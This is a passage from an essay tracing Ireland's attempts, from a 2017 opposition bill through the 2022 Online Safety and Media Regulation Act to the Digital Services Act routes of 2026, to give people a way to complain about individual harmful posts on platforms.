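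The committee's members evidently still liked the idea. In May 2019 the chair told politicians from other countries, at a meeting in Ottawa, about plans for an Irish regulator that could "force the 'takedown'" of harmful posts. *Naughton brings Ireland's proposals for Digital Safety Commissioner to International Grand Committee* (Naughton, 2019) describes the proposed legislation as the result of the committee's work, although the Law Reform Commission had designed the office and Ó Laoghaire had written the bill.

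Ó Laoghaire told the Irish Examiner, in *'Government delaying in creating digital safety role'*, that the bill was delayed because it had no money message. Under Article 17.2 of the Irish constitution, the Dáil cannot pass a law that spends public money unless the government recommends the spending in a message signed by the Taoiseach. The Dáil's own rules also blocked Committee Stage until the message arrived, even if the only spending was incidental. The Taoiseach decided whether to send a message for any bill that the chair of the Dáil ruled needed one.

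In *Government misuse of the 'Money Message'*, a report for the campaign group Uplift, Hederman (2019) counted 54 bills at committee that needed a money message, only three of which had received one. Hederman argued that the government was using the rule to veto bills it disliked for other reasons, and quoted lawyers who thought the rule should not cover minor administrative costs. That criticism is less persuasive for this bill, because a new regulator with staff and an office would have been a real expense.

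Ó Laoghaire's account is probably right, since it fits both the rule and O'Sullivan's explanation of why Labour had left the Commissioner out, although Hederman did not discuss his bill and the department's reply to the Irish Examiner did not address the money message. The rule does not explain why the committee published no report, because the committee needed a message only for the formal Committee Stage and could scrutinise the bill without one.

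The government could have sent the message, as it did for several other opposition bills, but it had decided to write its own law. In mid-2019 the deputy prime minister, Simon Coveney, told the Dáil that "the days of self-regulation online are over" and that a government bill might pass by the end of the year, according to The Journal's *Tánaiste says stricter online safety rules are needed*. Sinn Féin offered instead to work with the government to strengthen the existing bill.

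By January 2020 the government was about to publish an outline of its own bill. In Sinn Féin's *Digital Safety Commissioner must be progressed urgently*, Ó Laoghaire complained that starting again was "resetting the clock", and said the government would not have acted without his bill and pressure from children's charities. Such influence is plausible, as Weeks found that only 2.5% of the 883 private members' bills introduced between 2011 and 2022 became law, but 58 others influenced government bills. But Naughten had met two other ministers to discuss digital safety on 21 November 2017, nine days before Ó Laoghaire introduced his bill, and the revised EU directive would have forced Ireland to regulate video platforms anyway. The bill probably helped keep the idea of a Commissioner under discussion while the Taoiseach was unconvinced, but it was unlikely to be the only reason the government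 acted.

The bill lapsed when the Dáil dissolved on 14 January 2020. On 17 September 2020 the new Dáil revived it in the same motion as Howlin's bill, and both were again awaiting Committee Stage, according to the Oireachtas. Howlin's bill was law by the end of the year, but Ó Laoghaire's was still awaiting Committee Stage in 2024, according to the Oireachtas' *Digital Safety Commissioner Bill 2017* (2017). It would have lapsed again when that Dáil ended in November 2024, more than a year and a half after Coimisiún na Meán opened.

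## From government consultations to the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act

The government's own route to a law began on 21 November 2017, when Naughten met the ministers for justice and for children and they agreed to hold an Open Policy Debate. It took place on 8 March 2018 at the Royal Hospital Kilmainham in Dublin, two weeks after the Dáil debated the bill. More than 120 people took part, including charity workers, company representatives, parents and young people, according to Oireachtas records. Varadkar opened the event and announced that the government would prepare an action plan.

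Varadkar launched the Action Plan for Online Safety on 11 July 2018, giving six departments 25 actions to complete within 12 to 18 months. Action 18 was a promise to work with the communications committee on Ó Laoghaire's bill. The plan also covered education, public information and consultation, all of which the proposed Commissioner would have handled, according to the Oireachtas (2018). None of these actions helped people whose complaints a platform had rejected.

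### Why EU law favoured a single media regulator

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive already obliged Ireland to regulate television and on-demand services. The 2018 revision added video-sharing platforms, and member states had until 19 September 2020 to put it into national law. According to *Government consults on new Online Safety Act* (2019), a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, the directive required a national regulator to check that platforms had suitable measures to protect children and deal with criminal material and incitement to hatred, but it did not list forbidden content. Such measures included parental controls, age checks and a complaints procedure. This was systemic regulation, and it did not oblige the regulator to rule on individual videos.

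Each platform was regulated only by the country where it was established. For Facebook, Google and Twitter that was Ireland, so an Irish regulator would supervise them on behalf of the whole EU. A London School of Economics blog post described the resources of Ireland's regulator as "modest" for such a task.

The Broadcasting Authority of Ireland already applied the directive to television, and it wanted one regulator for both broadcast and online content. According to *Broadcasting Authority publishes submission to public consultation* (Cunningham, 2019), it argued that the same content now reached people by several routes and that regulators elsewhere in Europe needed a single point of contact. The authority had an interest in the outcome, since it expected to play a "leading role", but its argument was good, because a separate Digital Safety Commissioner would have had to share the regulation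 of YouTube with the broadcasting regulator or take over part of that regulator's work.

### The consultation of 2019

Richard Bruton, the new communications minister, announced plans for an Online Safety Act on 4 March 2019 and gave the public until 15 April to comment. He said the government could either turn the Broadcasting Authority into a Media Commission that included an Online Safety Commissioner, or leave broadcasting to a reformed authority and create a second regulator for social media and video platforms.

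At this stage the plan still included individual complaints. According to Cunningham (2019), in *Communications Minister proposes new law to protect children online*, a user dissatisfied with a platform's response could appeal to the Online Safety Commissioner, who would decide the appeal and could order the platform to remove the material within a set time. The Commissioner would also certify each company's safety code as "fit for purpose", demand regular reports and impose fines. Much of this resembled the 2016 design, although the Law Reform Commission had not proposed fines.

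Bruton suggested three kinds of harmful content: serious cyberbullying of a child, material promoting self-harm or suicide, and material encouraging people to starve themselves to a dangerous degree. He asked whether these examples were enough. His list was more specific than the 2016 draft or Ó Laoghaire's bill.

The department received 84 submissions, according to the Government of Ireland's *Regulation of Harmful Online Content*. The department published them on 27 June and a summary of their main themes on 25 July (Oireachtas, 2019). Respondents included technology and telecoms companies, broadcasters, state bodies, charities and members of the public.

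Google wanted the law to define harmful content precisely. Otherwise, it warned, users would become afraid to speak and smaller platforms would delete anything doubtful, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants urge restraint after push for ‘harmful content’ rules*. Facebook argued that a company that feared penalties might remove posts without weighing the rights of the people who wrote them (The Journal, 2019). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties shared the companies' concern about free speech, but it accused them of "platform censorship" and wanted any doubt resolved in favour of free expression, privacy and data protection. Farries (2019), in *ICCL submission to the public consultation on regulation of online content*, wrote that regulation by companies raised the same fundamental rights issues as regulation by the state.

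RCNI, a network of rape crisis centres, disagreed, arguing that potential harm should be enough to trigger take-down, without proof of actual or serious harm, because time mattered so much. This makes sense for intimate images, which can spread widely within an hour and which hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to post without consent. The same rule would be dangerous in the case of the angry customer and the builder, because almost any criticism could harm someone.

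Respondents disagreed less about individual complaints than might be expected. The Irish Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children wanted people to complain to the platform first, but said that platforms applied their rules inconsistently. Cybersafe Ireland, another children's charity, wanted the Commissioner to investigate serious complaints and issue take-down notices. The Broadcasting Authority proposed removal notices for Irish residents directly affected by harmful content. Even Facebook accepted that a regulator might order take-downs, but it wanted penalties only for platforms that "consistently and systematically" ignored valid orders.

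Google was more sceptical, and thought it wasteful for a regulator to repeat work that platforms already did. It had removed more than 8.7 million videos in the last three months of 2018, or about 95,000 a day, more than any public office could have reviewed. But the proposed appeals body would have seen only the cases in which someone disagreed with Google's decision and complained again.

Private messages were harder to regulate, because much bullying happens in group chats and reading those chats is a serious intrusion. The directive avoided this problem because its definition of a video-sharing platform includes popular social media services but excludes private messaging, as Coimisiún na Meán (2023) explained when it began work on its first code.

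### How individual complaints dropped out

On 16 October 2019 Bruton was still promising a complaints role. He told the Seanad, the upper house, that the Commissioner would hear complaints after the platform had considered them. In the same debate, recorded in the Oireachtas' *Children's Digital Protection Bill 2018* (2019), Senator Gerard Craughwell said someone had just impersonated him on Facebook and sent people "horrendous" messages. Facebook had removed the profile, but he could not find out who was behind it. Bruton replied that such cases would stay with the Data Protection Commissioner, so the woman in Sligo with the fake profile might have been sent there instead.

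On 7 November Bruton compared the plan to Australia's and repeated that the Commissioner would receive complaints and could require material to be taken down. Inforrm (2019), a media law blog, presented his evidence alongside a warning from Emer Shannon of Maynooth University that nearly all the research on the Australian office came from the office itself or from bodies linked to it. The Law Reform Commission had relied on the same kind of evidence three years earlier.

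Three weeks later, Bruton told the Dáil in a short written answer that the Commissioner would be part of a wider Media Commission. He listed the regulator's main powers, including audits, fines and blocking services in certain cases, but did not mention individual complaints (Oireachtas, 2019). His list may not have been complete, but the general scheme, or outline, of the bill also left them out when it appeared in January 2020. It relied on binding codes that the regulator would write for platforms.

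Catherine Martin, who took over the bill as media minister after a change of government, defended this choice. In June 2021 her department said it understood why people wanted an individual complaints mechanism but had "serious doubts" about whether one would work, according to the Oireachtas. It preferred to supervise how platforms delivered and moderated content, since that could improve matters for every user.

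### The committee asks for them back

Pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a parliamentary committee examines a general scheme, gave supporters of individual complaints another chance to make their case. On 21 July 2021 the committee heard from Alicia O'Sullivan, a law student. Someone had opened an Instagram account in her name and posted explicit images of another woman, pretending they were of her. Instagram was at first reluctant to remove the fake account, and deleted her real one. The fake account came down in less than 24 hours, but other women told her that fake accounts in their names had stayed up for about a week. She suspected that hers came down faster because more people had reported it.

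Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, and her head of investigations, Toby Dagg, spoke at the same meeting. Their evidence, in the Oireachtas' *General Scheme of the Online Safety and Media Regulation Bill* (2021), was the best available answer to the fear that complaints would overwhelm an Irish regulator. Inman Grant said her office had never been overwhelmed. It had received 186 complaints about the cyberbullying of children in 2015–16 and 934 in 2020–21. Dagg credited the law's requirements that people complain to the platform first and that the material be seriously harmful. Reports of intimate image abuse jumped by 600% around Easter 2020, and the Australian government gave the office extra money that year to deal with the increase.

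Dagg also gave an example of a case that supervising procedures might have missed. A video on social media showed and named a dead 15-year-old girl from an Aboriginal community in central Australia, where naming the dead is a strong taboo. Whoever posted it meant to cause distress. Even a platform with an excellent complaints procedure could still get such a case wrong, because a moderator who did not know about the taboo would see nothing wrong with the video. The platform removed it once the eSafety office explained.

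The Australian figures are encouraging for a scheme confined to Ireland. At the same rate per head, Ireland's five million people would have made about 180 complaints a year about the cyberbullying of children, and the EU's 450 million would have made about 16,000. The figures do not cover abuse of adults, for which Australia did not yet have a scheme. Inman Grant said that reports from adults overtook those about children within three months of her office's remit expanding to include adults.

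Civil liberties groups were more worried about the definition of harm. Liam Herrick of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that the regulator might order a post removed because it had made someone feel humiliated, according to The Irish Times' *State going ‘too far, too fast’ with online safety legislation*. The Irish Examiner's *Draft online safety bill 'vague' and 'lacks legal certainty'* reported that the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission called the definition "vague and open-ended". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2021) suggested first trying a milder statutory code, which platforms could choose to join in return for accreditation of their child safety standards. The code resembled the 2016 certificate and had the same weakness, because the worst platforms had little reason to apply.

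The committee published its report on 2 November 2021, with 33 recommendations. It called for an individual complaints scheme with effective take-down procedures, designed around the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. It also wanted the bill to name the Online Safety Commissioner explicitly. According to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Tourism, Culture, Arts, Sport and Media publishes Report* (2021), the committee also wanted platforms to report on their complaints every three months.

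Some of the committee's other recommendations would have made complaints much harder to decide. It wanted the law to cover defamation, breaches of privacy and disinformation, and to drop any reference to the poster's intentions. To decide whether a post was defamatory, a regulator would have had to investigate whether it was true. Cyberbullying can also be difficult to judge, but the regulator can often do so from the messages alone.

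Children's charities were delighted. The Children's Rights Alliance's *Media Committee Report a critical voice* (2021) said the existing scheme would create "a regulator that suits corporations not citizens", and that opposition to individual complaints came mainly from big technology companies. The companies had an interest in avoiding such complaints, but so did a small regulator that would have to supervise most of Europe's social media.

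### The expert group

Martin's bill of January 2022 still had no individual complaints scheme. Instead, it let nominated bodies, such as charities, make "super-complaints" to the Commissioner about harmful content on a service or a suspected breach of a code. A charity could have prompted an investigation into a problem that many children had reported to it, but an individual child could not have asked the regulator for a decision about a post.

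Martin gave four reasons for caution in the Oireachtas: the volume of content, Ireland's responsibility for services used by 450 million people, the need for due process, and doubts about how quickly the Commissioner could decide. The second reason was weaker than it looked because, although the directive made Ireland supervise platforms for the whole EU, the 2019 plan had presented the complaints scheme as part of a national law for Irish residents. EU law might have made that restriction difficult to defend, but the government could at least have explained why it dropped the restriction. Due process was a better reason, and critics had been raising it since 2016.

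On 24 January Martin appointed an expert group and gave it 90 days to find out whether a complaints scheme was workable. Isolde Goggin, a former head of the competition regulator, chaired it. Its members included Peter Tyndall, a former Ombudsman, and Brian O'Neill, who had chaired the 2014 advisory group that did not recommend a complaints regulator. The group consulted the public and spoke to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the Canadian ministry responsible for online safety and Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

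The group finished its report in May 2022, and Martin published it that September. It concluded that individual complaints were feasible, but only if the regulator introduced them slowly. The Government of Ireland's *Expert Group backs the feasibility of an Individual Complaints Mechanism* (2022) set out four stages:

1. The regulator makes codes on how platforms must handle complaints.
2. It monitors whether platforms follow them for at least 12 months.
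3. It opens a first scheme for content about children, covering one or more kinds of harm that are not tied to a criminal offence, such as cyberbullying.
4. It publishes a plan for extending the scheme.

Except in unusual cases, people would have to use the platform's own complaints procedure first. The regulator could pass complaints to other bodies, including the gardaí. The group also wanted complaints handling to have its own staff and money, so that a sudden rise in complaints would not take staff away from supervising platforms, according to The Irish Times' *Online regulator should take complaints from public, report recommends* (2022). A levy on the platforms could pay for this.

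This was a sensible compromise between the two approaches. If platforms handled complaints better, fewer people would need the regulator, as Ó Laoghaire had argued in 2018. But a child whom a platform had failed in 2022 would have to wait years for a remedy, and a delay in the first stage would delay all the others.

### The Act and the new regulator

Martin told the Oireachtas in September 2022 that the government planned to add the complaints scheme in the Dáil, because the Seanad had already passed the bill on 11 July. The Online Safety and Media Regulation Act, which provides for individual complaints, became law that December, more than two years after Ireland's deadline for implementing the directive.

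The Act divides harmful online content into two groups. The first is material connected with a long list of existing criminal offences. The second is cyberbullying and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, categories that were before the Oireachtas in June 2022. Material in the second group counts as harmful only if it creates a risk to someone's life, or a reasonably foreseeable risk of significant harm to their physical or mental health. This test addresses much of Herrick's objection, because a post that merely humiliates someone will not usually meet it, but it also excludes many posts that their targets would want removed.

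A company that breaks a code can be fined up to €20 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is greater. The new regulator can also order a platform to remove or restrict particular harmful material.

Coimisiún na Meán opened in March 2023 and took over the work of the Broadcasting Authority. Niamh Hodnett became the first Online Safety Commissioner and oversaw the first code, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan appoints Niamh Hodnett as a Commissioner to ComReg*. The regulator welcomed her successor on 17 November 2026 in its *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner*.

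The code dates from October 2024 and requires video-sharing platforms to protect the public, particularly children, from illegal and harmful content, according to Lexology's *Online Safety Regulation 2026 Ireland* (2026). Platforms had nine months to comply with Part B, which requires those that allow pornography to use effective age checks. Coimisiún na Meán opened its first formal investigation under the code on 8 September 2026 over concerns that X's age checks might be ineffective, according to its *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026). The code regulates platforms' systems, as the directive required, and could change what millions of children see, but it does not entitle an individual child to a decision about a particular post.

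### What a person can do about one post in late 2026

According to RTÉ, Martin expected in 2022 that people would be able to complain to Coimisiún na Meán about a child's safety online by the end of 2024. That was impossible on the expert group's timetable, under which the regulator would start designing the scheme only after adopting its code and completing 12 months of monitoring. It adopted the code in October 2024, so the monitoring could not have ended before October 2025.

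It is unclear whether the complaints provisions are now in force. If the regulator has followed the expert group's stages, any scheme must be very new and limited to children. In February 2026 an official told a parliamentary committee that the department was focusing on helping the regulator implement existing laws, according to RTÉ.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all kinds since February 2024, created another route. A person can report a post as illegal and, if the platform leaves it up, appeal through the platform's own complaints system. Someone whose post the platform has removed can also appeal. This fixes a fault that McIntyre and Belalba-Barreto had found in the earlier Irish proposals, which gave the poster no say.

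Either of them can then go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), opened on 8 September 2026 and is free to users in Ireland and the rest of the EU. It decides disputes about illegal content, including deepfakes and breaches of privacy, and about accounts that platforms have suspended on those grounds. If the platform loses, it pays the costs. Other dispute bodies can consider whether a post broke the platform's own rules, which matters for material that is cruel but legal.

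The woman in Sligo could therefore ask one of these bodies to decide whether the platform was wrong to call the fake profile of her a parody. In 2016, her case might have depended on the platform having missed a deadline. But the body's decision would not be binding on the platform. She can also complain to Coimisiún na Meán that the platform has broken the Digital Services Act, but that complaint is about the platform's conduct and need not lead to a ruling on the profile. She can ask the Data Protection Commission for help with the use of her photograph, or go to the gardaí if the profile amounts to a crime. She may still have to go to court to get an order that the platform must obey.
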